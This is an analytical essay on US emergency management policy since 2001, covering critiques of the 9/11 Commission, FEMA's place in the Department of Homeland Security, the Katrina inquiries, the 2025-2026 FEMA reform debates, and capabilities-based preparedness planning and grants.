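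In his review, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004) praised the report's historical chapters but argued that the recommendations were not based on them. He also criticised the discussion of the four failures for not explaining how different policies could have prevented the attacks. Falkenrath had been Bush's deputy homeland security adviser, so he was assessing an inquiry into his former colleagues. Posner accused the commissioners of neglecting scholarship on surprise attacks and organisations. The political scientists Austin Long and Joshua Rovner (2005) raised the use of theory in the title of their paper, *The Perils of Shallow Theory*.

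Posner thought a single director might make matters worse. Information would move slowly up the bureaucracy, some of it would get lost, and analysts would be under more pressure to agree. He preferred several agencies with different sources and habits, since they are less likely to make the same mistake, and compared a central intelligence chief to a central planner trying to run an economy. The Alberta Law Review's reviewer was sympathetic but argued that intelligence agencies have no equivalent of the prices that bring scattered knowledge together in a market, so someone must still coordinate them.

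The commissioners would reply to Falkenrath that the director was a remedy for bad management. In January 2000 the CIA had followed two future hijackers to Malaysia and lost them in Bangkok, and nobody at headquarters thought it was their job to make sure someone found them again. The 9/11 Commission explicitly tied its proposals to such cases. This is a good argument for putting someone in charge, but it means that the most prominent reform addressed a different failure from the one the commissioners had ranked first. A Hoover Institution essay defended the new law on different grounds. It conceded that the law's biggest reforms did not necessarily follow from the lessons of the attacks, but argued that several were needed anyway.

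Falkenrath's demand to know what would have prevented the attacks is hard to meet. When some al-Qaeda recruits could not enter the United States, the plotters used others. The Commission therefore doubted that stopping the two men from Malaysia at the border would have prevented the attacks, particularly since neither was one of the pilots. Clarke conceded that the attacks would have happened even if the new administration had taken his policy advice immediately. When attackers can replace their losses, investigators can seldom show that a defence would have stopped a plot, only that it would have made the plot harder to carry out.

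### Common procedures for the response

The measures that the 9/11 Commission recommended for the aftermath of an attack would be equally useful after an earthquake. The Commission wanted emergency agencies throughout the country to adopt the incident command system, and to form a unified command whenever several agencies or jurisdictions were involved. It supported Bush's decision to make federal grants conditional on this. It also asked for more radio frequencies for emergency services and legal protection for crews who help neighbouring jurisdictions. For private companies, it endorsed a voluntary standard based on an existing one for disasters and business continuity.

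The Commission based its case for incident command partly on a comparison between the Pentagon, where the system had generally worked, and New York, where coordination was poorer. The comparison is suggestive, but New York's responders had the harder task. Older events strengthen the case for incident command. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, an article on why emergency agencies repeat their mistakes, quotes the official review of the Oklahoma City bombing, which found that the incident command post had been in three places within the first few hours. Coordination broke down in both that bombing and Hurricane Andrew, as Quarantelli would have expected.

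Federal grants were the exception to this common approach. The commissioners wanted them to depend strictly on risk and vulnerability, with Washington and New York at the top. They asked for a panel of security experts to write benchmarks based on factors such as population density and critical infrastructure, but admitted that these would be "imperfect and subjective". Population and infrastructure are easier to measure than an attacker's intentions, and grants that ignored them were hard to justify. But Posner pointed out that an attack on a small town might frighten people more, by showing them that nowhere was safe.

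The former commissioners formed a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for their proposals. Its *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) gave the government a C on incident command and an F on distributing grants by risk; one city had spent its homeland security money on air-conditioned garbage trucks.

The sociologist Kathleen Tierney criticised the Commission for neglecting research on disasters. It could have used research on convergence, the movement of people and supplies into a disaster area. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), scholars had studied convergence for nearly fifty years and found that it brings badly needed help but is very hard to manage. Incident command organises agencies, so unless the commander plans for them, it has no obvious place for hundreds of strangers with shovels or for the boat crews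 who took people out of Lower Manhattan.

The commissioners gave ordinary people some attention. They wrote that civilians would almost always be the first to respond to an attack, but their remedy was better preparation by employers, who can train their own staff but cannot organise outside volunteers. Tierney's criticism is therefore fair with regard to the response, and it is similar to Posner's complaint about the research on surprise attacks.

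Tierney was more broadly concerned with what the government had done since September 2001. *Recent Developments in U.S. Homeland Security Policies* (Tierney, 2005) described profound changes in the American policy system, including new laws, presidential directives and the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. In *Testimony on Needed Emergency Management Reforms*, she later attributed some of the flaws that Katrina exposed to poor decisions made after the attacks. The Commission cannot be responsible for the largest of those changes, because FEMA had already been part of the new department for 16 months when the commissioners reported.

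## Moving FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security, and the test of Hurricane Katrina

President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002. The Act brought all or part of 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Customs inspectors, border agents, airport screeners, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service joined it. FEMA moved in on 1 March 2003. Its director had reported to the president, but its head was now one of several under secretaries who reported to Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security.

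The first three items in Congress's list of the department's primary missions were preventing terrorist attacks, reducing the country's vulnerability to them and limiting the damage they did. Further down the list, Congress asked the department to act as a focal point for natural and man-made crises, and told it not to neglect work unrelated to homeland security. The Act also kept FEMA's task of protecting the nation "from all hazards", so all-hazards planning still had a basis in law. But FEMA, whose staff of about 3,000 dealt mainly with storms and floods, now had to compete for money and attention inside a department that Congress had created to stop attackers.

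### The arguments for and against the merger

In June 2002, the Bush administration argued for a single department, saying that more than 100 government organisations shared responsibility for homeland security and that none had it as a primary mission. It argued that one department could handle both preventing attacks and recovering from them, and could give planners the intelligence they needed about likely attackers.

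Before the September 11 attacks, the Hart-Rudman Commission, a bipartisan panel that reviewed national security between 1998 and 2001, had proposed a homeland security agency with FEMA at its centre. Frank Hoffman, who directed the panel's research on the subject, told Roberts that FEMA would have needed "significant resources and culture shock" to fill that role.

The argument about intelligence had some merit. An official in FEMA's mitigation division told Roberts that few of his colleagues had security clearances or knew anyone who could see information about threats. But the merger could only partly solve this problem, because the CIA and the FBI stayed outside the new department.

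James Lee Witt, FEMA's director under President Clinton, was the merger's best-known critic. He often pointed out that FEMA had responded to more than 500 emergencies and major disasters in the 1990s, and that only two were terrorist attacks. Those counts are a fair guide to how FEMA's staff would spend most of their time, but they don't show how much harm the next attack could do.

Witt had more direct evidence about FEMA's access to the president. He had dealt with Clinton personally, but his successors had to go through the secretary of homeland security. FEMA employees told Roberts that policy changes now had to pass through several layers of the department. Before, they could take them straight to the White House or Congress. One congressional committee chairman called Witt for help with wildfire relief because the department had not returned his calls, although Witt had left office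 in 2001.

Critics also worried about funding. According to Roberts, much of the new money for emergency management was only for terrorism preparedness, and training for chemical or biological attacks has little value in a hurricane. The Office for Domestic Preparedness, which paid for much of that training, moved from the Justice Department to the new department's border and transportation directorate. Some FEMA employees said the office hardly consulted them.

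Tierney objected to the change in culture because she thought police and military organisations were gaining influence over emergency management and people who understood disasters were losing it. In an example from Roberts, Major General Bruce Lawlor, Ridge's chief of staff, asked FEMA for a "battle book" listing what the government would do in each type of disaster. The request puzzled FEMA's veterans, who had spent a decade replacing separate plans with a common one. One considered filling the book with the same instructions on page after page.

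### The attempt to remake FEMA

Bush's appointees had begun to turn FEMA towards terrorism before September 2001. Joe Allbaugh, who had managed Bush's election campaign, became its director in February 2001. In May he re-established an Office of National Preparedness, mainly to train local responders for terrorist attacks. He also tried to end Project Impact, a programme of grants and education that Witt had started to help communities withstand disasters. When an earthquake struck Seattle, one of the programme's model cities, the mayor said on national television that Project Impact was why the city had suffered so little damage. Roberts suspects that Seattle was also lucky in where the earthquake struck. Congress restored the programme's funding.

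After the merger, the White House and Ridge told a policy team to write a completely new plan for responding to disasters. The team's draft of 14 May 2003 called for a "new paradigm" and listed awareness and prevention where emergency managers would have listed mitigation. It made natural disasters one of five categories, alongside terrorism, civil unrest, technological accidents and special events that needed extra security.

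State and local officials disliked the draft because they had already invested in existing definitions, plans and procedures, and new ones would take time and money. Some people in the department agreed with them. A FEMA director told Roberts that the team's instructions "had to be reversed 180 degrees". The planners replaced their 53-page draft with an 11-page version that kept the familiar procedures and added terrorism to them. The Homeland Security Council, which advised the president, approved this version on 30 September 2003.

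Roberts thinks FEMA resisted the change because it had earned a reputation for handling natural disasters well, which made politicians reluctant to interfere with its mission. His account relies heavily on interviews with current and former FEMA officials, who had reason to favor that explanation. States and localities also raised most of the objections to the draft, and they might have done so even if they had thought less of FEMA. FEMA had kept its methods but lost its access to the president and its control over preparedness money. Roberts wrote in 2004 that it would take several years to see whether the agency could withstand these losses.

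### A new plan, and less preparedness work

The department issued the full National Response Plan in December 2004. It replaced the Federal Response Plan, kept the system of common functions and grew to more than 400 pages. Two of its provisions mattered when Hurricane Katrina struck the following year.

The National Response Plan allowed the secretary of homeland security to send a principal federal official to a disaster as his representative. FEMA already had a federal coordinating officer at each major disaster, and only that officer had legal authority to direct other federal agencies. The plan also had an annex for catastrophes, which allowed federal agencies to send help before a state asked for it. The annex was intended mainly for disasters with little or no warning.

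In July 2005 Michael Chertoff, who had succeeded Ridge, announced plans for a separate preparedness directorate. It would handle grants, training and exercises, leaving FEMA with response and recovery. He argued that this would let FEMA concentrate on its core work while specialists prepared for attacks and natural disasters together.

Michael Brown, who had led FEMA since Allbaugh left in 2003, had been fighting such proposals for two years. He warned Ridge in a September 2003 memo that separating preparedness from response would damage FEMA's relationships with the states and lead to a badly coordinated response. The phases of emergency management depend on one another, as Tierney argued, and people who train with local officials before a disaster are useful to them during it.

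FEMA had lost its grants for fire services and state emergency managers by 2004. But Chertoff's new directorate did not begin work until 1 October 2005, so it could not have caused the failures of the previous month.

### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina reached Louisiana on the morning of 29 August 2005. Levees and floodwalls failed, and water covered about 80 per cent of New Orleans. More than a million people had left the region, but many residents of the city had no car. Mayor Ray Nagin had ordered everyone out only the day before. Tens of thousands gathered at the Superdome stadium and the convention centre. Buses began to take the general population out of the Superdome on 1 September, three days after landfall. For years the usual count of the dead was about 1,800; the National Hurricane Center revised its own figure to 1,392 in 2023.

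Officials had rehearsed a disaster much like Katrina. In July 2004 FEMA paid for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which an imaginary slow storm flooded New Orleans and killed about 60,000 people. Participants drafted plans for rescue and shelter but did not finish the transport plan. FEMA then put off some of the follow-up work because it was short of money.

During Katrina, the department's operations centre received reports of broken levees on Monday morning. At six that evening it still reported that, according to preliminary information, the levees had not been breached. At about that time Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer in the city, flew over a large breach and told Brown what he had seen. On Tuesday evening Chertoff declared an incident of national significance, the plan's term for a disaster needing full federal coordination. He named Brown as his principal federal official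 and replaced him ten days later with Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard. Brown resigned on 12 September.

### What the three inquiries found

A select committee of the House of Representatives published its report, *A Failure of Initiative*, in February 2006. Democratic leaders had declined to appoint members, although a few Democrats from the Gulf states took part. The committee blamed every level of government. It contrasted Katrina with the "failure of imagination" described by the 9/11 Commission, because officials had foreseen the flood and still acted late. It thought Chertoff should have activated the National Response Plan's emergency arrangements by the Saturday before the storm. It found that FEMA had too few trained staff and that its response teams were not ready. It also reported that emergency managers widely believed the loss of preparedness work and experienced people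 had weakened the agency. The committee made no recommendations.

The White House published *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* later the same month. Frances Townsend, the president's homeland security adviser, led the review, so the administration was evaluating its own response. She focused on how the government organized that response and found weaknesses in unified management, federal command, officials' knowledge of the plans, and regional planning. For instance, Admiral Allen lacked the authority he needed over federal agencies until he also became the coordinating officer. Townsend made 125 recommendations, including a larger role for the military in catastrophes, and wanted FEMA to stay in the department.

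*Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, published by the Senate's homeland security committee in May 2006, identified four causes of the failed response: officials had neglected long-standing warnings, made poor decisions around the time of landfall, relied on systems that failed, and not provided effective leadership. More than 15 per cent of FEMA's posts had been vacant for over a year before the storm, and its senior political appointees had little relevant experience. The committee recommended abolishing FEMA and replacing it with a stronger organisation within the same department.

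The budget figures are more disputed. Brown complained that FEMA had permanently lost nearly 15 per cent of its basic operating budget since joining the department, partly because the department took money for shared costs. Department officials replied that spending on FEMA's core work had grown. Both claims could be true, because several programmes had moved in or out of the agency and the two sides may have counted different ones. The vacancies are better evidence of a weaker FEMA, because they left it with fewer people to do its work.

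### The Post-Katrina Act

Congress rejected the Senate committee's proposal to abolish FEMA. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed on 4 October 2006, strengthened the agency and kept it in the Department of Homeland Security. Preparedness grants, training and exercises returned to FEMA on 31 March 2007. Some functions of Chertoff's directorate, including infrastructure protection and cybersecurity, stayed elsewhere in the department.

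The Act dealt with several of the complaints about the merger. It made FEMA a distinct entity, which the secretary could not reorganise at will. The administrator became the principal adviser on emergency management to the president as well as to the secretary, and could make recommendations directly to Congress. The president could give the administrator a seat in the cabinet during a disaster. Nominees for the post had to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. Congress also barred principal federal officials from directing the incident command structure or overriding the coordinating officer.

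Congress thus accepted much of the case against the 2003 arrangement but kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security. Comparing the explanations for what had gone wrong makes that choice easier to judge.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Planners had foreseen the combination of hurricane and flood in the Hurricane Pam exercise, although Chertoff said in the first week that it had exceeded their foresight. Officials can still lack the means to deal with a disaster they foresee. The government had sent a record amount of supplies to the region before landfall, and they ran out. The scale of the disaster explains the shortages and some of the delay, but not the operations centre's false report on Monday evening or Chertoff's wait until Tuesday. Some failures were also outside FEMA, as the Army Corps of Engineers had designed and built much of the flood protection that gave way.

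All three inquiries identified poor leadership as one cause, and the evidence for it is good, since named officials had information and failed to act on it. But it is hard to blame the merger for Brown's appointment. Allbaugh brought him into FEMA as general counsel in 2001, when the agency was still independent and had long been known as a place to put political supporters. By 2005 Brown had also led the response to several hurricanes.

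Joining the department did not by itself ruin an agency. The Coast Guard joined on the same day as FEMA, and all the inquiries praised it for rescuing or evacuating more than 33,000 people after Katrina. But the 2002 Act had protected the Coast Guard from reorganisation and made its commandant report directly to the secretary. Congress gave FEMA similar protection in 2006. The Coast Guard also had its own boats, helicopters and crews, whereas FEMA had to persuade others to send theirs, so weaker access to senior officials may have hurt FEMA more.

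FEMA's record in other hurricanes also fails to show that independence was decisive.

| Storm | FEMA's position | Federal response |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew, 1992 | Independent | Slow; the president bypassed FEMA |
| Four Florida hurricanes, 2004 | In the department | Supplies arrived quickly, but auditors criticised some aid payments |
| Katrina, 2005 | In the department | Late and disorganised |
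| Sandy, 2012 | In the department, with the 2006 protections | Quick at first; many residents waited longer for help with rebuilding |
| Maria, 2017 | In the department, with the 2006 protections | Too few staff and too little food and water in Puerto Rico |

These storms differed in too many ways for a fair test. Florida had an experienced state agency, and 2004 was an election year. Roberts cites research finding that disaster aid in the 1990s rose in election years, even after allowing for the severity of the disasters. Sandy struck a wealthy region with good roads, and Maria hit an island soon after another hurricane had emptied FEMA's warehouse there. Still, FEMA has failed outside the department and succeeded inside it, so its position does not determine whether it succeeds.

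The remaining explanation is the focus on terrorism. Brown told senators in February 2006 that natural disasters had become the department's "stepchild", and that officials would have reacted at once if terrorists had blown up the levee. He was defending his own record, but the department's inspector general also concluded that preparation for terrorism had overshadowed preparation for natural hazards. The catastrophe annex also fits this explanation. Officials did not use it for Katrina, and one reason the department gave was that the annex was for disasters without warning, and forecasters had tracked this storm for days. Surprise attacks were a major concern when the annex was written, though the same rule would have suited an earthquake.

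Even so, if terrorists had breached the levees, New Orleans would have needed the same boats, buses, food and shelters. As the House committee feared, a department that could not provide them after several days' warning would probably have done no better after an attack. Katrina therefore suggests that the government had neglected the functions common to preparing for storms and for terrorism, and it is poor evidence that the two require different preparations.

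The inquiries established that officials had foreseen the flood and that particular decisions came late, and the dates rule out Chertoff's new directorate as a cause of the slow response. The inquiries could not separate the effects of the merger from those of the focus on terrorism, because both followed the September 11 attacks and affected FEMA's money and staff at the same time. An independent FEMA might have had the same vacancies if the president and Congress had still cared mostly about terrorism. Brown's conduct also complicates the argument about access to the president. During the crisis he often bypassed Chertoff, his superior, and spoke directly to the White House, which left Chertoff less informed, and the response was still slow.

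### Whether FEMA should leave the department

In January 2025, President Trump talked of "getting rid" of FEMA and created a FEMA Review Council, led by the secretaries of homeland security and defence, to examine it. In May 2025 Cameron Hamilton, the agency's acting head, told a House hearing that he did not think abolishing FEMA was in the public interest. He lost his job the next day, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions* (2026).

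The council argued for months about whether FEMA should remain in the department, become independent or move under the National Security Council. CNN obtained a draft of the council's report in December 2025 and found that some members, several FEMA veterans and most public comments favoured more independence. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, opposed it and prevailed in the draft, which credited the department with providing resources, budgeting support and "intelligence capabilities". Supporters of putting FEMA in the department had made largely the same argument in 2002. The draft also proposed cutting FEMA's staff by half.

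Labowitz (2025), in *FEMA's Turbulent Year and Uncertain Future*, interviewed two former administrators who disagreed about the move. Pete Gaynor, who led FEMA in Trump's first term, called it "a gigantic distraction". He said the administrator is already the president's principal adviser on disasters, and that no secretary had ever stopped him from speaking to the president. Deanne Criswell, who served under President Joe Biden, replied that this depended on the administrator getting on with the secretary, as she had but others had not. She also thought a cabinet seat would help most in long-term recovery, when the administrator has to coordinate departments whose leaders outrank her.

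Gaynor himself gave an example that supports Criswell's position. Noem was then reviewing every FEMA expense above $100,000, and he said that threshold made no sense for an agency that may have to spend billions of dollars in days. The Post-Katrina Act had protected FEMA's functions and its advice to the president, but a secretary who controlled its spending could still slow the agency down. The current dispute is mostly about this kind of control and the cost of disaster aid, and much less about terrorism than the 2002 dispute was.

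The council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. The council repeated the draft's statement that it was "time to close the chapter on FEMA", but wanted a smaller federal agency to replace FEMA. The Washington Times (2026) called this an "end-it-then-mend-it approach". The council dropped the plan to halve the staff. It also removed the recommendation to keep FEMA in the department, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump-appointed panel calls for overhauling how FEMA operates*. This left open whether the agency should be independent.

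Most of the council's proposals concern aid after natural disasters. It wanted states to lead more of the response and to receive money soon after a disaster, instead of claiming back their costs later. The Congressional Research Service describes these payments as lump sums set by a formula based on the affected population and the hazard's characteristics. Such a formula would probably suit a hurricane better than an attack. The council also proposed a higher threshold for federal help and a larger role for private flood insurance. Its report has no legal force, and most of the major changes would need an act of Congress, as CBS News reported in *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*.

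Congress's own proposal, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, or FEMA Act, would take the agency out of the department, as Recamara (2026) explains in *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*. Supporters told a hearing in July 2026 that the bill would also make it easier for survivors and local governments to get help, according to Newhouse (2026) in *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*. The House transportation committee approved the bill in September 2025, but the full House had still not voted on it by 16 July 2026, as Davidson (2026) reported that day in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*. In May, the Senate had no companion bill.

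Representative Delia Ramirez wanted a more radical change, breaking the Department of Homeland Security into standalone bodies. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* that Ramirez was turning the idea into a bill.

The administration had meanwhile backed away from abolishing FEMA. Trump nominated Hamilton, who had lost his job for defending the agency, and the Senate confirmed him. He took over on 10 August 2026 as the first permanent administrator of Trump's second term, according to Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*. David Richardson, who had tried to eliminate the agency when he led it in 2025, told Hersher (2026), in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, that the administration had given up that goal.

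In late November 2026, FEMA's place in government appears to have been the same as after the Post-Katrina Act. *Beyond the Storm*, the House Homeland Security Committee's notice for a 19 November hearing, listed Hamilton as the witness on whether the agency was ready for its mission. If Congress does not pass the FEMA Act before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

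## Deciding what to prepare for: scenarios, capability lists, grants and risk registers

Officials have to decide which dangers local police, fire and health departments should prepare for. In December 2003 President George W. Bush told the Department of Homeland Security to write a national preparedness goal that balanced terrorist attacks against large natural and accidental disasters. His order, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8, also asked for special emphasis on terrorism.

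The department chose capabilities-based planning to satisfy both instructions. This means deciding which abilities a range of possible events would require and building those, instead of writing a plan for each event. The Pentagon had adopted the method in 2001, when it could no longer be sure which enemy it would fight next. Emergency planners likewise could not tell whether the next disaster would be an earthquake or a bomb, but they knew that either might fill the hospitals.

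### From scenarios to capabilities

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the new name of the General Accounting Office, reviewed the department's work in July 2005. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes these steps:

1. The Homeland Security Council wrote 15 national planning scenarios.
2. The department listed the tasks that each scenario would require. State and local officials helped to remove duplicates, which left more than 1,600 tasks.
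3. They picked out about 300 critical tasks, mainly those that would save lives, prevent serious injuries or limit major damage.
4. They grouped the critical tasks under 36 target capabilities, each with a desired outcome.
5. The department planned to set different targets for different classes of community, according to population, density and critical infrastructure. Communities would compare their abilities with the targets, and federal grants would go to the most important gaps.

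A town could rely on a neighbour's bomb squad or a federal team instead of owning every capability, as long as it had arranged access beforehand.

One of the scenarios was an influenza pandemic. The critical tasks included coordinating medical services, immunising people and controlling the release of public information. Immunisation belonged to a capability called mass prophylaxis, giving many people protective treatment against a disease. The desired outcome was to reach everyone affected in time to prevent deaths and injuries. A city would then have to work out how many clinics, staff and doses it needed.

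The anthrax attack scenario calls for the same entry on the capability list, mass prophylaxis, but it can require far more clinics. Suppose that a city has 600,000 people and that each clinic can treat 500 an hour. People who have breathed in anthrax spores need antibiotics quickly, so the city might aim to reach everyone in 48 hours. A clinic open day and night could treat 24,000 people in that time, so the city would need 25. In an influenza pandemic, vaccine usually arrives in batches over weeks or months. If the city vaccinated people over 50 eight-hour days, each clinic could treat 200,000 and three would be enough. A city that had prepared only for influenza would therefore be 22 clinics short after an anthrax attack.

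### Twelve attacks and thirty shared capabilities

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were attacks. Four were chemical, four were biological, and the others involved a nuclear device, a radiological device, a conventional bomb and a cyberattack. The remaining three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Some state and local officials told GAO that they doubted the scenarios were plausible and questioned why so many concerned terrorism.

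The department replied that the scenarios were not forecasts. The Homeland Security Council had left out events for which it thought responders already had well-tested capabilities, and events whose demands another scenario covered. This is why floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, were missing. Officials also said they were less concerned about natural disasters because they had long records and seasonal patterns to work from. They had chosen to plan from the consequences of events because the probability of a terrorist attack was so uncertain.

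That is a reasonable way to look for gaps, so including 12 terrorism scenarios among the 15 did not imply that terrorism made up 80 per cent of the danger. The council's confidence about familiar disasters was less justified. The council included a major hurricane, but seven weeks after the review the government handled evacuation and supplies badly during Hurricane Katrina, and large floods require both as well.

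When GAO's auditors examined the 36 capabilities, they found that 30 applied to attacks and disasters alike. The department agreed with their classification.

| Kind of work | Capabilities | Shared | Terrorism only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all areas (planning, communications) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Protection | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 3 | 0 |
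| Total | 36 | 30 | 6 |

Department officials said that about 80 per cent of the tasks would be needed in any scenario. One expert told the auditors that managing the Pentagon response on 11 September had meant carrying out five routines at once, for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

Both sides of the dispute could cite these figures accurately. A fire chief who thought terrorism had displaced natural disasters could cite the 12 scenarios, and a department official could reply with the 30 capabilities, since most of what the chief built for an attack would also help in a flood. The figures are compatible because planners started with the scenarios and ended with the capabilities. Someone who thought attackers needed separate planning could point to the prevention row, which has no shared capabilities.

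The total of 30 depends partly on how finely the department divided the work. It listed medical surge, triage, medical supplies and mass prophylaxis as separate response capabilities. Merging its 21 response entries into seven broader ones would have left 16 shared capabilities out of 22, or 73 per cent instead of 83, without changing what responders could do. The count also gives managing volunteers the same weight as analysing intelligence.

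Some of the classifications are also debatable. The auditors treated bomb disposal as an all-hazards capability because police squads dealt with explosives long before 2001. Most of those explosives came from people who meant harm, so "all hazards" here includes adversaries other than terrorists. The department classed critical infrastructure protection as a terrorism capability, although the auditors pointed out that many of its tasks were ordinary mitigation. Shatterproof glass, for example, reduces injuries in a storm as well as a bombing.

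Scale is a more serious omission. GAO acknowledged that a terrorist attack could require more capabilities at once, and more people and equipment for each. A hospital can have the right capability and still run out of room. According to the Homeland Security Council, about 15 times as many uninjured people sought treatment after the attack on the World Trade Center as people with smoke inhalation.

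The list also doesn't account for how an attacker might respond to the preparations. A city that opened 25 crowded clinics after an anthrax attack would have to guard them, whereas in a pandemic it would mostly have to manage the queues. Five departments told the auditors that they had already written rules for entering a scene where an attacker might have left a second device. Such rules were becoming part of the response to any emergency, which could slow rescues after accidents.

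### Grants for terrorism and the priorities of local responders

Congress gave the department almost $2.4 billion in fiscal year 2005 for its three largest grant programmes for first responders, all aimed at terrorism. Programmes for all hazards received about $960 million, most of it for fire departments, so terrorism programmes had about 71 per cent of the money. They had also grown fastest. The main state grant rose from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion, and the grant for large cities rose from $21 million to $885 million.

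For 2006, the Bush administration requested about $2.6 billion for terrorism programmes and $720 million for the other programmes. It proposed cutting grants to fire departments from $715 million to $500 million.

These labels exaggerate the division, because a radio that a town buys for terrorist attacks also works in a flood. Department officials told GAO that they accepted dual use as long as the purchase supported terrorism preparedness. Local responders preferred dual-use equipment partly because crews stay practised with what they use every week, and one official wanted to avoid equipment "rotting on the shelf". In 2007 Congress confirmed in law that the main grants could pay for dual-use preparations, but it also reserved at least a quarter of the money for police work to prevent terrorism.

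Between May 2004 and May 2005 the auditors interviewed 69 first-responder departments and state emergency officials in ten states. Not every department answered every question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the federal training, exercises and grants focus on all hazards? | 31 of 39 disagreed |
| Do you need more freedom to spend grants on likelier events? | 37 of 69 said yes |
| Is the response to terrorism like the response to other disasters? | 37 of 54 said mostly or very similar |
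| Is recovery alike? | 31 of 51 said mostly or very similar |
| Is prevention alike? | 29 of 52 said mostly or very different |

The auditors chose the departments for variety, not at random, so the answers cannot be generalized to the whole country. Many of the responders accepted the case for common preparation but objected to how the federal government was spending the money. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with unconventional weapons.

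They were probably right about their own towns, but that does not settle what the federal government should pay for. A town that expects a flood every few years has good reason to buy its own boats but little reason to buy nerve agent detectors, even if the country needs some of its towns to have them. Federal money to prepare for rare attacks can therefore make sense, although this reasoning does not show how much is enough.

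In the interviews, first responders complained about federal priorities. Their answers could not show how a federal department would perform in New Orleans, so Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), published soon after Katrina, went too far in suggesting that the interviews might have predicted the federal response to the hurricane.

The more damaging finding was that nobody could tell what the grants had achieved. The department had no basic standards for comparing the performance of first responders, although its agencies had awarded $11.3 billion in four years. It also had no settled way to rank the gaps, because the scenarios left out probability. GAO warned that the grants would continue without a solid risk-based framework until at least October 2008. Although the department planned from consequences, it still had to judge likelihood later, when it chose between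 more clinics in one city and a bomb squad in another.

Meanwhile, politics determined how part of the main homeland security grant was distributed. Every state received at least 0.75 per cent of the grant, and these minimum shares made up 40 per cent of it.

### Local assessments under Presidential Policy Directive 8

The department did not publish its final preparedness guidelines until September 2007. On 30 March 2011 President Barack Obama replaced Bush's order with Presidential Policy Directive 8, which kept the capabilities but reorganised the system around them. The new national goal had 31 "core capabilities", later 32, grouped under prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Mitigation did not have its own heading in 2005.

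FEMA also began asking states and large cities to write their own scenarios for the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment. A community chooses the threats and hazards that concern it most and describes a specific event for each, with a place, a time and an estimate of the damage. It then sets a target for each capability, such as the number of people it must be able to shelter, and compares the target with its current capability. States and cities must complete the assessment to receive the main preparedness grants.

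In FEMA's later versions of the exercise, planners base the target for each capability on the event that would strain it most. If a coastal city expects its worst plausible hurricane to leave 8,000 people in need of shelter and a bombing to leave 600, it sets its shelter target at 8,000. It might base its targets for surgery and crime-scene searches on the bombing. The city can set these targets without estimating whether a bombing is more likely than a hurricane. This method also restores the influence on planning that storms lost under the national scenarios.

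This method is better suited to response than to protection. The city can prepare to treat 200 bomb victims, but an attacker could exceed that number by setting off two bombs. The exercise also doesn't establish whether a barrier would stop an attack or move it elsewhere. A city that hopes for grants may gain from reporting large gaps, so its own assessment is weak evidence of how well it has prepared.

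### Attacks in the 2011 national risk assessment

Obama's advisers wanted the national goal to reflect risk, so the department carried out a Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011. Truthout's *Key assessment of climate threats cyberwar and terrorism goes missing under Trump* describes how the department gathered data from federal agencies and the intelligence services on dangers ranging from hurricanes and chemical spills to terrorist attacks. The department compared 23 kinds of event: nine natural, four accidental and ten deliberate.

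Analysts estimated how many times a year each kind of event would happen and how much harm it would do. They could start from past events for earthquakes and floods, but relied heavily on specialists' judgement to estimate how many attacks would succeed each year. They therefore treated an attacker's decision as a frequency, as they did a flood.

A year earlier the National Research Council had concluded that nobody could meaningfully combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. The department partly addressed this problem by reporting wide ranges of uncertainty and looking for differences of roughly a factor of ten or more, so a moderately bad estimate might not have changed its broad conclusions. But a wide range around a fixed frequency still doesn't account for how attackers respond when the government strengthens a defence.

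The thresholds also made the frequencies hard to compare. An earthquake counted only if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses, whereas an armed assault counted if it killed or injured one person. Assaults could look far more common than earthquakes partly because the department set a much lower threshold for them.

The unclassified summary, published in December 2011, concluded that the variety of serious dangers confirmed the need for all-hazards, capability-based preparedness. Almost any list that included both pandemics and bombings would have supported that conclusion. The department classified most of the detailed results, and Truthout later reported that the data and analysis appeared to be unavailable to the public. Secrecy is useful because an attacker could use a published ranking, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the quality of the estimates.

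### The Trump administration's objection to all-hazards planning

In *Executive Order 14239* of 18 March 2025, President Trump told his national security adviser to review infrastructure policy and "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". He ordered a similar review of preparedness policy, covering Bush's Directive 5 on managing incidents and Obama's Directive 8. The order revoked neither directive. Trump also asked the secretary of homeland security to simplify the government's overlapping lists of functions, including the emergency support functions that had organised federal disaster aid since 1992.

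Trump wanted a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. The White House released it about a year late, on 24 June 2026, according to IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026). In the strategy, the White House criticizes all-hazards planning mainly on financial grounds. It writes that disasters keep costing taxpayers more, and that the federal government has become the main bearer of risk "even for the most routine incidents". It accuses states of relying on federal grants to manage known, predictable or recurring disruptions.

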